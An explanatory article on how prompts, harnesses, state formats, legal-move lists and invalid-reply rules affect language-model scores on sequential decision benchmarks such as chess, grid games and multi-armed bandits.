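# Benchmarking language-model agents on sequential decision tasks: prompts, answer formats and fair comparison

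## Sequential decision tasks and the parts of a language-model benchmark

In a sequential decision task, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action can affect later observations, options or rewards. Examples include chess, maze games, sliding puzzles, and choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Such tasks have long served as benchmarks in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, and evaluators now use them to test language models too. Because these models read and write text, an evaluator has to write the text that presents the game and the program that turns each reply into a move. These choices can change a score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one OpenAI model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with one setup and 99.9% with another.

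In a sequential decision task, the state is the complete situation at one moment, including whatever the agent cannot see. The observation is what the agent receives at that step. An action is a move, and the transition is the rule that produces the next state from the current state and the action, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward is a number that scores what happened, either after every step or only at the end. An episode is one run from the starting state to the end. For two-player text games, *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a function $P(s,a)$ that gives a probability distribution over next states, a function $\Omega(s)$ that gives the observation, and a function $\rho$ that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to the final position.

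The multi-armed bandit is about the simplest sequential decision task. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave it to three language models. The agent chooses among $K$ buttons, or "arms", for $T$ presses. Pressing button $a$ gives a reward of 1 with a fixed, hidden probability $\mu_a$ and 0 otherwise. In their main version, one button had a reward probability of 60% and the other four had 40%. Only the agent's information changes during an episode. The agent never learns what an unpressed button would have given, so if it settles early on a mediocre button, it can stay there for the whole episode.

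In a sequential task, the agent's moves determine its later inputs. Two models that differ on move 3 may face different positions from move 4 onwards, and the evaluator is then comparing their answers to different problems. This doesn't happen in a test made of separate questions, because the evaluator fixes every input in advance. All models see the same questions, and a wrong answer to one doesn't change the next.

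### One turn of a grid game

Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, describes a suite of 37 small grid games and gives enough of the machinery to follow a single turn. In the game KeyDoorPuzzle the agent must fetch a gold key, open a gold door, fetch a red key, open a red door and walk to a goal. Around the model sits the harness, the software that builds prompts, keeps memory, offers tools and turns replies into actions (Berseth's definition likewise covers everything between observation and action; many papers say "scaffold"). One turn goes like this:

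1. The environment, the program that runs the game, holds the state as arrays of numbers. The grid is 11 by 11. The agent stands at column 1, row 4, facing north with an empty inventory, and the gold key lies one cell to the north. None of the 200 allowed steps has gone by.
2. The harness's observation formatter turns the arrays into text. In the ASCII version a `#` marks a wall, `^` the agent and `Kg` the gold key.
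3. The prompt builder joins that observation to fixed instructions. These list six actions, from 0 (do nothing) through 1 (move up) to 5 (interact), state the objective, and ask for a single integer. The memory component would add earlier turns here, but in this harness it adds nothing, so the model gets the rules and the current map and no history at all.
4. The model replies. A budget setting cuts it off after 100 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Under the plainest preset a good reply is just "1". A second preset asks for two to four sentences of reasoning, a chain of thought, and then a last line with the word ACTION and a number.
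5. The parser extracts the number from the reply and passes it to the environment. A reply that the parser cannot read, or that names a move the rules forbid, is an invalid action. Here the environment's list of valid moves leaves out 3, move left, where a wall stands.
6. The environment applies the transition. The agent now stands at column 1, row 3, on the key's cell, and the step counter reads 1. If the episode has not ended, the formatter starts again on the new state.

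The model runs only in step 4. The other components also interact in ways that are easy to miss. The reasoning preset causes two problems that have nothing to do with keys and doors. It puts the answer on the last line, so a model that writes four long sentences can hit the 100-token limit before it gets to the number, leaving the parser no answer to read. It also adds a request for reasoning to a system message that already ends "Respond with ONLY the action number, nothing else", so the model receives conflicting instructions.

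The definition of "action" depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary between agent and environment. Xie and colleagues count the model's complete reply as the action, which makes the parser part of the environment. In Agentick, the action is the integer the parser outputs, which makes the parser part of the agent. A reply that can't be parsed is therefore a bad move under Xie and colleagues' definition but a harness failure under Agentick's.

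### What the score belongs to

Switching between those two presets raised the Agentick score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, from 0.023 to 0.228, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a hand-written reference program. The weights, games and random seeds stayed the same. Each score measures the model together with a prompt, a memory, a parser and a budget, so neither is more real than the other.

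The bandit experiments show that the prompt can also change a study's overall conclusion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues built 32 prompt designs by combining five yes-or-no choices and also varied the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the replies. In more than 60% of runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button again after some early rounds. With a hint to explore, a table of average payouts computed by the harness, and a chain of thought, it earned about as much as a standard bandit algorithm. No other combination of model and prompt in the study explored reliably. A claim about whether GPT-4 can explore therefore needs to name the prompt.

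Trouble starts when two scores come from different harnesses and a reader compares them anyway. The harness is then a confound: a feature of the test that changes the score and can pass for a difference in ability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) has a simple case. It covers three models on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, and changes only the setting that selects one of four harnesses. With the harness called tool-calling, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o both scored 0.667. With the one called react, GPT-4o scored 0.400. Suppose one laboratory publishes the Haiku result from tool-calling and another publishes the GPT-4o result from react. A reader would see a lead of 27 points that vanishes when both models use tool-calling. (The gap is four tasks out of fifteen, each run once, so its exact size means little.)

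Researchers disagree about how large the problem is in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that among leading models on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the scores of six leading models spanned only 4.9 points in one harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.9% to 55.4% when its harness changed. This comparison somewhat favors their thesis because it is limited to models of similar strength, whose scores cannot differ by much. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that the harness's effect varies by benchmark. Its measure of how closely model rankings match across harnesses ranges from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce published research. Both figures have wide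 error bars, but a ranking from a benchmark near the low end probably should not be assumed to hold in other harnesses.

### Three questions a benchmark can ask

The right harness depends on the evaluator's question. An evaluator may want to know how models compare under one shared interface, how well a model can do with the best setup anyone can find, or how well it does as people normally use it. The right way to treat Agentick's 100-token limit, for example, is different for each of these questions.

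A comparison under a shared interface can keep the limit as long as it applies to every model. *Claw-Eval* (2026) is strict about this, and its harness contains no prompt, wrapper or retry rule for any particular model. It also avoids commercial products such as Claude Code, on the grounds that a score obtained with one partly reflects the product's engineering and can't be reproduced after the next update. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a similar official leaderboard, which gives every model the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. These restrictions are meant to keep human insight into the games from affecting the score, and there was evidence that it can. A hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

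Testing every model under the same conditions can still favour some models. A 100-token limit hurts a wordy model more than a terse one, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed harness gives a clean ranking only for that harness. Evaluators can at least check for favouritism. *Claw-Eval* reports how often its tool format rejected each model's calls. Three models from other companies had lower rejection rates than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is some evidence that the format does not favour the Claude family.

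Measuring the best a model can do requires removing the limit on reply length, because a failure that a longer reply would fix doesn't show what the model can do at its best. Safety testers usually want this measurement because, for them, underestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, tells evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the model and harness they have, then sort the remaining failures by whether better prompting or tooling could fix them. A checklist from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes fixing egregious failures and trying every prompt technique that might help.

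Token budgets should also be generous. AISI plotted the fewest tokens that any agent had needed on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and this number grew with the time the task takes a person. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which can look like an inability to handle long tasks. The best-setup approach makes models harder to compare, because one may have had a month of prompt tuning and another an afternoon. If the evaluator tunes on the same episodes that count towards the score, part of the gain is also luck.

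When a model is tested as deployed, the limit should be whatever the product imposes, sensible or not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for testing this way and recommends that evaluators use the settings of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Under these settings, the model keeps its earlier reasoning, and a summary replaces old material when the conversation grows too long (compaction). OpenAI has an obvious interest in this recommendation because the settings raised its scores. But the argument is sound for anyone deciding whether to use the product, and Zhang and colleagues, who have no such stake, similarly hold that a single benchmark number is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. Deployed performance still differs from best performance, because products limit tokens and their users seldom write tuned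 prompts.

ARC Prize tests models in a minimal shared harness and in a second one with the provider's own context-management features, and it labels and publishes the two sets of results separately. When GPT-6 Astra played in a third setup, where it could write and run code, ARC Prize interpreted the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Why early errors matter more

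A model with 99% accuracy scores about 99 on a test of 100 separate questions, but it finishes only about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) of episodes that require 100 correct moves in a row. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if each step succeeds with probability $p$, a model can complete a task of roughly $\ln s / \ln p$ steps with probability $s$. For a 50% chance of completing the task, 99% accuracy per step allows about 69 steps and 99.9% allows about 693. The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. Many games let a player recover from errors, which makes completion more likely than the formula predicts, but errors are also not independent, which makes it less likely.

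Sinha and colleagues showed this with a deliberately repetitive task. The model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then one word per turn, and had to keep a running total of the matching numbers. To separate the effect of past mistakes from that of length, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate with a long, correct history but still got worse when it contained errors. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed level, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

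That exception may be narrower than it looks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles with a failed attempt in the context. The models tended to make errors similar to those in the attempt, though the strongest models did so less, and labelling the attempt as wrong did not generally eliminate the effect. The results may differ because Sinha's reasoning models saw only wrong totals from earlier turns, while these models saw a whole faulty argument they could follow.

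An agent's mistake can also persist in the state of the task, outside the text the model reads. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that treat an early wrong table or misdiagnosis as correct and build on it, producing work that is consistent but wrong. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the record, which is what the model reads about the past, from the world, which is the actual state. They paused 319 episodes of a planning task after an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the record, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. With a truthful note about the error, 66% of the remaining targets were right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the record so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, while the world kept the wrong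 one, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The two edits differ in more than truthfulness, since one adds a user's note and the other changes the agent's own action, so the experiment does not establish why the second one lowers performance.

Each reply can therefore affect the next input in two ways, through the history and through the state it changed. Agentick's memoryless harness leaves out the history, so the model sees the state its earlier replies produced, such as the corridor it moved into, but not the replies themselves.

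Faults in the harness compound in the same way. *Claw-Eval*'s tool format rejected 3.3% of calls across 14 models, which would matter little in a test of separate questions. But if rejections were random, an agent making 50 calls would avoid them all only about 19% of the time. Most agents can retry, but each retry uses up budget and may leave an error message in the history that the model reads on its next turn.

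## Showing the model the current state and accepting its move

A model can lose a game of chess without choosing a bad move, because it misreads the board or replies in a form that the harness can't use. How often this happens depends on four decisions by the evaluator. The evaluator can present the state as prose, a grid of characters, a compact notation or an image. The prompt can include the state, or the model may have to request it with a tool call, a command that the harness carries out and answers. The harness may list the legal moves or leave the model to work them out. Finally, if the model gives an invalid action, the harness can ask again, deduct points, play a random move instead, or end the game as a loss.

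### One position in several forms

The usual notation for a single chess position is Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which fits the board into one line. The starting position is `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`. Capital letters stand for White's pieces and lowercase letters for Black's, digits count empty squares, and slashes separate the rows. The fields after the board give the side to move, the remaining castling rights, any square where an en passant capture is possible, and two move counters. A plain grid of characters is easier for a person to read but leaves out castling rights and en passant. Portable Game Notation (PGN) lists the moves of the game so far, so the reader has to replay them to find the current position.

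A model can give different answers when the same information is presented in two forms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 500 positions from the openings of real games and used a template to turn each FEN string into prose without losing information. Six models then scored both versions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). GPT-5.1's two scores were within 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight, for 97.4% of the positions. Grok 4.1 Fast's were that close for only 54.2%. Its scores were further apart on 124 positions, and on the other 105 at least one reply was missing or gave a score so extreme that it implied a forced checkmate. Each model saw each version only once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.

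The same models often misread FEN when pieces were in unusual places. Hu and colleagues removed the pawns from some positions and rotated the board by 180 degrees, which should leave the evaluation nearly unchanged. No model gave consistent scores for more than 10.6% of the rotated pairs. In 818 replies, the model rejected a legal position on the grounds that one side had more than one king. A benchmark that produces unusual positions, for example by using an opponent that moves at random, may therefore test FEN reading more than a few ordinary openings would suggest.

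In grid worlds, the results depend on what the model has to work out. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) asked models where an agent would end up after a series of actions, and described the world in three formats. Models got 56.8% right with running prose, 59.3% with JSON (a software format made of labelled fields) and 61.1% with a short prose header followed by a bulleted list of the same fields. These differences are small compared with the study's margin of error, which is up to 5.5 points for one model's success rate over all 320 instances. JSON came second on success but last on the average distance between the predicted and true positions. Malek and colleagues ran this comparison on an earlier set of models and then used the bulleted format throughout, so it's unclear whether the formats would rank the same way for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which they tested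 later.

Other studies found much larger effects. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) used StepGame, a set of questions about where one object lies relative to another, given a chain of sentences about the objects in between. GPT-5.1 averaged 74.3% from the sentences and 88.1% when a trimmed grid replaced them. With a chain of one link the sentences worked better, 99% against 92%, but with ten links the grid led by 84% to 58%. (These are single questions, with no actions to take.)

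*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tested four models on finding the shortest path through a maze, shown either as a visual grid or as an adjacency list, a text that names the cells connected to each cell. All but GPT-5-mini did better with the list. On 7×7 mazes, Gemini solved 80% from the list and 16% from the grid.

These two results may both arise because a model does best when the text states the relation that the task depends on. Finding a path depends on which cells connect. An adjacency list states this directly, whereas a model reading a grid has to infer it from the positions of characters. Questions about relative position depend on where things are, which a grid shows. This is only a plausible reading, since the two studies used different tasks and models.

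The format may also matter less once the prompt contains other help. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) tests a method that collects corrections from a model's failures and adds them to its prompt. On a 10×10 grid task, including an ASCII map (a map drawn in keyboard characters) raised early success from 15% to 21%, but at the method's best, the scores were 39% with the map and 37% without it.

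A change of format can also do part of the task for the model. *TopoBench* (2026) includes a puzzle in which the solver draws bridges between islands until each island has the right number. One group of tools returned the puzzle as an ASCII grid, and another returned computed facts in JSON, such as how many bridges an island still needed. Adding one of the JSON tools raised success by 16 points. The model could derive the computed facts from the grid, but only unreliably, and the JSON tool supplied them directly. The gain therefore doesn't show that models read JSON better than grids. To test that, an evaluator would have to present the same facts in both formats.

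A fair comparison of images with text gives the model the same information in both. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) shows each model the same board as a picture, in one of four styles, and as lines of characters. Row and column numbers can appear in both the picture and the text. If only the text had them, a lower score on pictures might reflect the missing numbers instead of poor vision. When a question concerns one cell, a magenta dot marks it in the picture and a second grid marks it in the text.

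### LLM Chess and the cost of asking for the board

In the experiments so far, the model received the state without asking. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) made models request it. For every move, the harness opens a new conversation in which the model can fetch the board, fetch the legal moves, or make a move. The prompt contains neither the position nor earlier moves. The model forfeits the game if it doesn't make a move within ten turns, or if it fails three times on one turn to give a usable reply. A game that reaches 100 moves is a draw.

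The first opponent picks legal moves at random. Each model plays Black in 30 games, and its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{games}} + \frac{1}{2},$$

expressed as a percentage. A draw is thus worth half a win, and two random players would each score about 50.

On average, models without special training in reasoning forfeited 71.9% of their games, lost 2.8% by checkmate and won 0.7%. Reasoning models forfeited 24.4%, lost none by checkmate and won 45.4%. These averages cover only the 44 models that scored above zero. Another 35 models scored zero and forfeited every game.

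Many of these failures came from the design of the interface. Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games by using up ten turns without making a move, which Kolasani and colleagues say typically happens when a model keeps alternating between the two requests for information. Including the board and legal moves in the prompt eliminates that kind of loss. Across 76 models, there were about 123 replies with no recognizable action and about 75 with an illegal move per 1,000 moves.

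Forfeits also affect rankings. DeepSeek-R1 won 7 of its 30 games and forfeited 18. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o won one game, drew 27 and lost two. By the formula above, DeepSeek-R1 scores 31.7 and GPT-4o 48.3, so DeepSeek-R1 ranks well below GPT-4o despite winning more games. The ranking is fair as a measure of how reliably a model can operate this interface, and Kolasani and colleagues do name instruction-following as a central goal, but it is a poor measure of which model plays better chess.

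Another experiment partly separates the two abilities. DeepSeek-R1 and a weaker model proposed replies, and a non-reasoning model from the GPT-4.1 family combined them into the final answer. The forfeits stopped, and the score rose from 32.3 to 62.9. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9 to 78.9. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini each scored below 50 on their own, so most of the chess skill probably came from the reasoning models, whose scores under the default harness had understated it.

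Kolasani and colleagues then changed parts of the setup for two reasoning models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort:

| Setup | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Default: board and legal moves both behind tool calls | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board in the prompt, legal moves behind a tool call | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves in the prompt, board behind a tool call | 68.3 | 93.3 |
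| Both in the prompt, only the move action left | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Default with an ASCII board | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Default with a FEN board | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN board, no legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Default plus the earlier moves | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Only the move action, plus the earlier moves | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| Default, playing White | 78.3 | 83.3 |

With only the move action left, o4-mini rose from 73.3 to 96.7. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to choose the right action when they have several. Fewer forfeits can't explain o4-mini's improvement, because it had none in 74 games under the default setup. It drew 41 of those games, so the improvement must have come mainly from turning draws into wins. o4-mini may sometimes have moved without looking at the board, since the default prompt lets a model fetch only the legal moves and pick one without knowing where most of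 the pieces are.

o4-mini also seems to have had trouble reading the default board, which is made of Unicode chess symbols. Replacing that board with FEN raised the model to 95.0, even though it still had to fetch the board. For Grok 3 Mini, the notation made almost no difference.

The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence because each score is based on 30 games. Playing White raised Grok 3 Mini's score by 16.6 points, more than any other change did. But White scores only about 54% between equally strong human players, so much of that gain comes from either chance or something odd about how the model plays Black.

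Scores against a random opponent also measure move quality only roughly. Adding the earlier moves cut o4-mini's serious blunders from 11.2% to 1.6% of its moves but raised its score by only 3.4 points. o3 at medium effort won every game, so a better format could not have raised its score. An evaluator who repeats these ablations with current models will probably need a stronger opponent.

### Two baselines for the same result

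The effect of removing the legal moves depends on which row of the table is the baseline. Without them, o4-mini scored 86.7. The main text of *LLM CHESS* compares this with the default score of 73.3 and suggests that some models may do better relying on their own reasoning.

But this setup differs from the default in two ways. The Unicode board doesn't show castling rights or en passant, which a model needs in order to work out the legal moves, so Kolasani and colleagues replaced it with FEN when they removed the list. The paper's appendix therefore names the FEN setup as the proper baseline. In that setup o4-mini had the list and scored 95.0. The two changes then come apart as follows:

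$$73.3 \xrightarrow{\text{switch to FEN}} 95.0 \xrightarrow{\text{remove legal moves}} 86.7.$$

FEN raised the score by 21.7 points and removing the list lowered it by 8.3, so the apparent benefit of having no list came entirely from FEN. For Grok 3 Mini the choice of baseline hardly matters, because its score falls by 25.0 points against the default and 26.6 against FEN.

A second problem affects every comparison of board formats in this study. When a model tries an illegal move, the error message includes the position in FEN, whichever format the experiment is testing. A model in the Unicode condition that tries an illegal move therefore sees the notation that helped o4-mini most, which would tend to make the formats look more alike than they are. An evaluator can avoid this by writing error messages in the same format as the observation.

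### Lists of legal moves

Smaller models may depend completely on a list of legal moves. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on chess puzzles, rewarding each move according to a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning. In their prompt ablations, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B learned nothing meaningful without legal moves in the prompt. This may be because the models couldn't track the effect of a move, which would make it hard to work out which moves are legal. In a separate test, the untrained models were given a FEN string and one to five moves, and never produced the correct resulting position. By contrast, o4-mini still scored 86.7 without a list, though against a weak opponent.

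Move notation also made a large difference. Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), used in chess books, names the piece and its destination, as in `Nf3`. The Universal Chess Interface (UCI) format, used by chess programs, gives the start and end squares, as in `g1f3`. Both models learned with SAN and did far worse with UCI. Hwang and colleagues suspect that SAN is more common in the text language models learn from.

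Some of SAN's advantage may come from the extra information it carries. SAN marks a capture with `x`, a check with `+` and checkmate with `#`, and UCI marks none of these, so a list of legal moves in SAN can work as a hint. In one example in the paper's appendix, the list includes `Qg7#`, which identifies the winning move to anyone who knows the symbol. The trained model chose it after reasoning that was mostly confused. Removing the `+` and `#` signs from the list would be an easy way to test this explanation.

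In the same study, models reached similar accuracy whether they were given the board in FEN, PGN or both. This seems to conflict with o4-mini's jump of 21.7 points, but Hwang and colleagues trained their models on each format before testing them, so the models had a chance to adapt to an awkward format. Most benchmarks use a format that the model has not seen before the evaluation.

Models sometimes choose illegal moves even when given a list of legal ones. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) always includes the full list and still records many illegal moves. In chess, Qwen2.5-72B made about 0.27 per turn, GPT-4o 0.027 and o1-preview none. (The paper's column headings give these figures as percentages, but they only make sense as fractions.) Kolasani and colleagues also saw models fetch a list of legal moves and then choose moves that weren't on it.

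Yao and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that illegal moves become more common as games get more complex. Seven of the 14 models made more illegal moves per turn in tic-tac-toe than in chess. Llama 3 70B made 0.406 per turn in tic-tac-toe and 0.045 in chess, although it had a list of legal moves in both games and tic-tac-toe never has more than nine. Difficulty with the rules can hardly explain that difference, and the required move format is a more likely cause. Yao and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare tic-tac-toe, where a move needs two coordinates, with Connect Four, where it needs one.

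Whether to include a list of legal moves depends on what the score should measure. Like the computed facts in *TopoBench*, the list takes work away from the model. Kolasani and colleagues included one because many models would otherwise cluster at the bottom of the scale, where their scores couldn't distinguish them. That makes sense for a test of strategy, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model understands the rules should leave the list out and report illegal moves as a separate result.

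### When the reply is unusable

A model's score depends partly on how the benchmark handles invalid actions. In LLM Chess, a model that never gives a usable reply scores zero. If the harness instead played a random legal move each time, the model would in effect be a random player facing a random opponent, and would score about 50. Many of the 35 models that scored zero would probably have scored close to 50 with the same replies, so their zeros aren't evidence that they play worse chess than a random player.

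Random substitution hides invalid replies in the final score. If 20% of a model's replies are invalid, about a fifth of its moves are random, which may lower its score only slightly against a weak opponent but a great deal against a strong one. A penalty keeps the failures visible, either as lost points or as a lost turn in games that allow one. The evaluator must then decide how many points to deduct for an invalid reply, and the ranking can depend on that number. Asking again is closest to how people use these systems, but it gives the model extra tokens and often extra information through the error message.

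Some evaluators discard failed games, which can inflate the scores of models that fail on hard positions. Kolasani and colleagues excluded games with timeouts when the opponent was the random player. Against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength, they say they counted timeouts as losses. At the engine's second level, o4-mini with high reasoning effort timed out in 8 of 30 games, but the results list only 22 games and a score of 56.8, which suggests that the timeouts were left out. Counting them as losses would lower the score to about 41.7. Raising the time limit from ten to 20 minutes per reply barely helped, as 7 of 29 games still timed out.

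Forfeits are harshest in long games. Suppose each reply has probability $q$ of being invalid, the model gets $k$ attempts per move, and the attempts are independent. The probability of getting through $N$ moves without a forfeit is

$$P(\text{finish}) = \left(1 - q^k\right)^N.$$

If the model gets one attempt per move and 1% of its answers are invalid, it has a 37% chance of finishing 100 moves, the same as with 99% accuracy per move in the earlier example. With three attempts, it forfeits only if it fails three times in a row, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each move, so it finishes 99.99% of the time. Even with a 10% invalid rate, it would finish about 90% of 100-move games with three attempts per move, but almost none with one.

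Real attempts are not independent, so retries usually help less than this. Let $r$ be the chance that an attempt fails when the previous attempt at the same move has just failed. Three attempts then all fail with probability $q r^2$. For a model whose first replies are invalid 1% of the time:

| Chance that a retry also fails | Chance of forfeiting one move | Chance of finishing 100 moves |
|---:|---:|---:|
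| 1% (independent) | 0.0001% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 78% |
| 90% | 0.81% | 44% |
| 100% | 1% | 37% |

*SPIN-Bench* provides evidence of strong dependence between failed attempts. It gives models ten attempts, and ten illegal moves in a row lose the game. At GPT-4o's rate of 0.027 illegal moves per turn in chess, ten independent failures would have a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$. GPT-4o lost 5.3% of its chess games this way, so its illegal moves must have come in clusters. If its games lasted about 20 turns on average, the losing streaks alone would account for nearly all of its illegal moves.

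One reason is that some positions are much harder than others. In UCI, a pawn that promotes needs an extra letter for the new piece, as in `e7e8q`. If promotions come up on 1% of a model's moves, and it always forgets this letter but makes no other mistakes, its average invalid rate is 1%. A model that makes errors at random on 1% of its moves has the same rate. Retries would almost always fix the random errors, but they would never fix the missing letter unless the error message explained the problem.

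The way models generate text adds to the effect. LLM Chess sets the temperature to 0.3 for models that allow it, which keeps replies fairly similar across attempts. At a temperature of zero, a harness that resends the same prompt would usually get the same invalid reply. If the harness keeps the failed reply in the conversation, the model may imitate it, as *Contextual Drag* found for failed attempts at other problems.

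A good error message gives the model clearer instructions for its second attempt than it had for its first. When LLM Chess can't recognize an action, for example, it lists the valid commands and asks for an exact match. Some models evidently recover well from errors. Llama 3 70B made more illegal moves per turn in chess than GPT-4o but never made ten in a row, which Yao and colleagues interpret as skill at self-correction.

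Evaluators can measure the dependence by logging every attempt and comparing the failure rate of first replies with that of retries. If 1% of first replies fail but 60% of retries do, the model has a specific problem that more retries are unlikely to solve, and the failed positions will probably show what it is. Evaluators can also use the log to report wins, draws, ordinary losses and forfeits separately. Readers can then work out what the score would have been under a different rule, as they can here from the counts for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

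## Stating the rules, the goal and hints

Besides the current state, the evaluator has to give the model the game's rules and goal, and sometimes the scoring rule. Many prompts also contain a hint, which is advice about how to act well, or a worked example of good play. Hints and examples can supply part of the skill that the evaluator wants to measure. The multi-armed bandit is a good case for distinguishing them from the rules, because its rules take about three sentences and the only hard part is deciding when to try something new.

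### What each part of the prompt gives away

The basic prompt of Krishnamurthy and colleagues states the number of presses and that each button's reward probability is fixed. Because the probabilities never change, old results stay valid and the agent can average over the whole episode. The number of presses determines how long the agent can use what it learns. Testing an unknown button can be worthwhile with fifty presses left, but with one left, the agent has no later press in which to use the result. An evaluator who omits these facts is testing whether the model can infer them, which is a harder task.

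The goal in that prompt is to maximize total reward, so every press of a poor button costs something. If the evaluator only scored the agent's final guess about which button is best, pressing poor buttons would cost nothing except the presses themselves, and the agent should explore more. Small changes to the goal can therefore change what good play is. (Asking for a shortest plan in Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, likewise poses a harder problem than asking for any plan that works.)

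Even the numbers in a scoring rule can work as a hint. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on a bandit with three arms. The arms' average rewards were 75, 50 and 25 in one version and −25, −50 and −75 in another. The second version subtracts 100 from every reward in the first, so the best strategy is the same. But the models explored substantially more when the rewards were negative, unless they had already tried every arm in the positive version. This is probably because a negative score in ordinary text means that something went wrong, while a positive one looks good enough to stick with. The effect was large for Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, but appeared in only one setting for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

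Hints can be very short. The buttons prompt that worked for GPT-4 changes "You are in a room" to "You are a bandit algorithm in a room". The added words name a field with well-known textbook methods, so a model trained on those textbooks can recall a strategy instead of working one out. Another version, in which the agent chooses advertisements instead of buttons, fully explains that good play requires balancing exploration and exploitation.

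Worked examples can show a format or a strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show the answer format with the placeholder COLOR, which avoids drawing attention to any particular button. An example of a strategy reveals far more. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on sample answers that calculate a standard bandit formula for each arm and pick the arm with the largest result. If an evaluator put one of those answers in a prompt, the model would only have to repeat the calculation with new numbers, and the benchmark would mostly test arithmetic.

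### Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

Pressing an arm in order to learn about it, even though another arm looks better so far, is exploration. Pressing the arm that looks best is exploitation. Researchers usually measure the combined result as regret, the expected reward that the agent loses by not pressing the best arm every time:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right).$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the payout probability of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pressed in round $t$. In the five-arm bandit introduced earlier, the best arm pays out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, so each wrong press adds 0.2 to the regret. An agent that presses at random for 100 rounds averages 80 wrong presses and a regret of 16.

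The greedy rule presses every arm once and from then on presses whichever has the highest average so far. It fails often, and for this bandit a lower bound on how often is easy to work out. Suppose the best arm pays nothing on its first press and at least one other arm pays 1. The best arm's average is then 0, the other arm's average can never fall all the way to 0, and the greedy rule never presses the best arm again. The probability of this is

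$$0.4 \times \left(1 - 0.6^4\right) \approx 0.35.$$

The best arm can also drop out later, after a few unlucky presses, so the real failure rate is higher.

Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) avoids this by adding a bonus to the average of each arm that the agent knows little about. A common version presses the arm with the highest value of

$$\text{average} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n$ is the number of times the agent has pressed that arm. The bonus shrinks with each press of the arm and grows slowly while the agent neglects it, so no arm drops out for good.

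Thompson sampling explores randomly instead. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate, draws one rate from each distribution, and presses the arm with the highest draw. If all payout rates are equally likely at the start, an arm with $w$ wins and $l$ losses has the distribution $\text{Beta}(w+1,\, l+1)$. An arm with few presses has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw even if its average is poor.

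Suppose there are three arms, and after six rounds blue has won 2 of 3, green 1 of 2 and red 0 of 1:

| Arm | Average | UCB value | Chance that Thompson sampling picks it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue | 0.67 | 1.76 | 55% |
| Green | 0.50 | 1.84 | 32% |
| Red | 0.00 | 1.89 | 13% |

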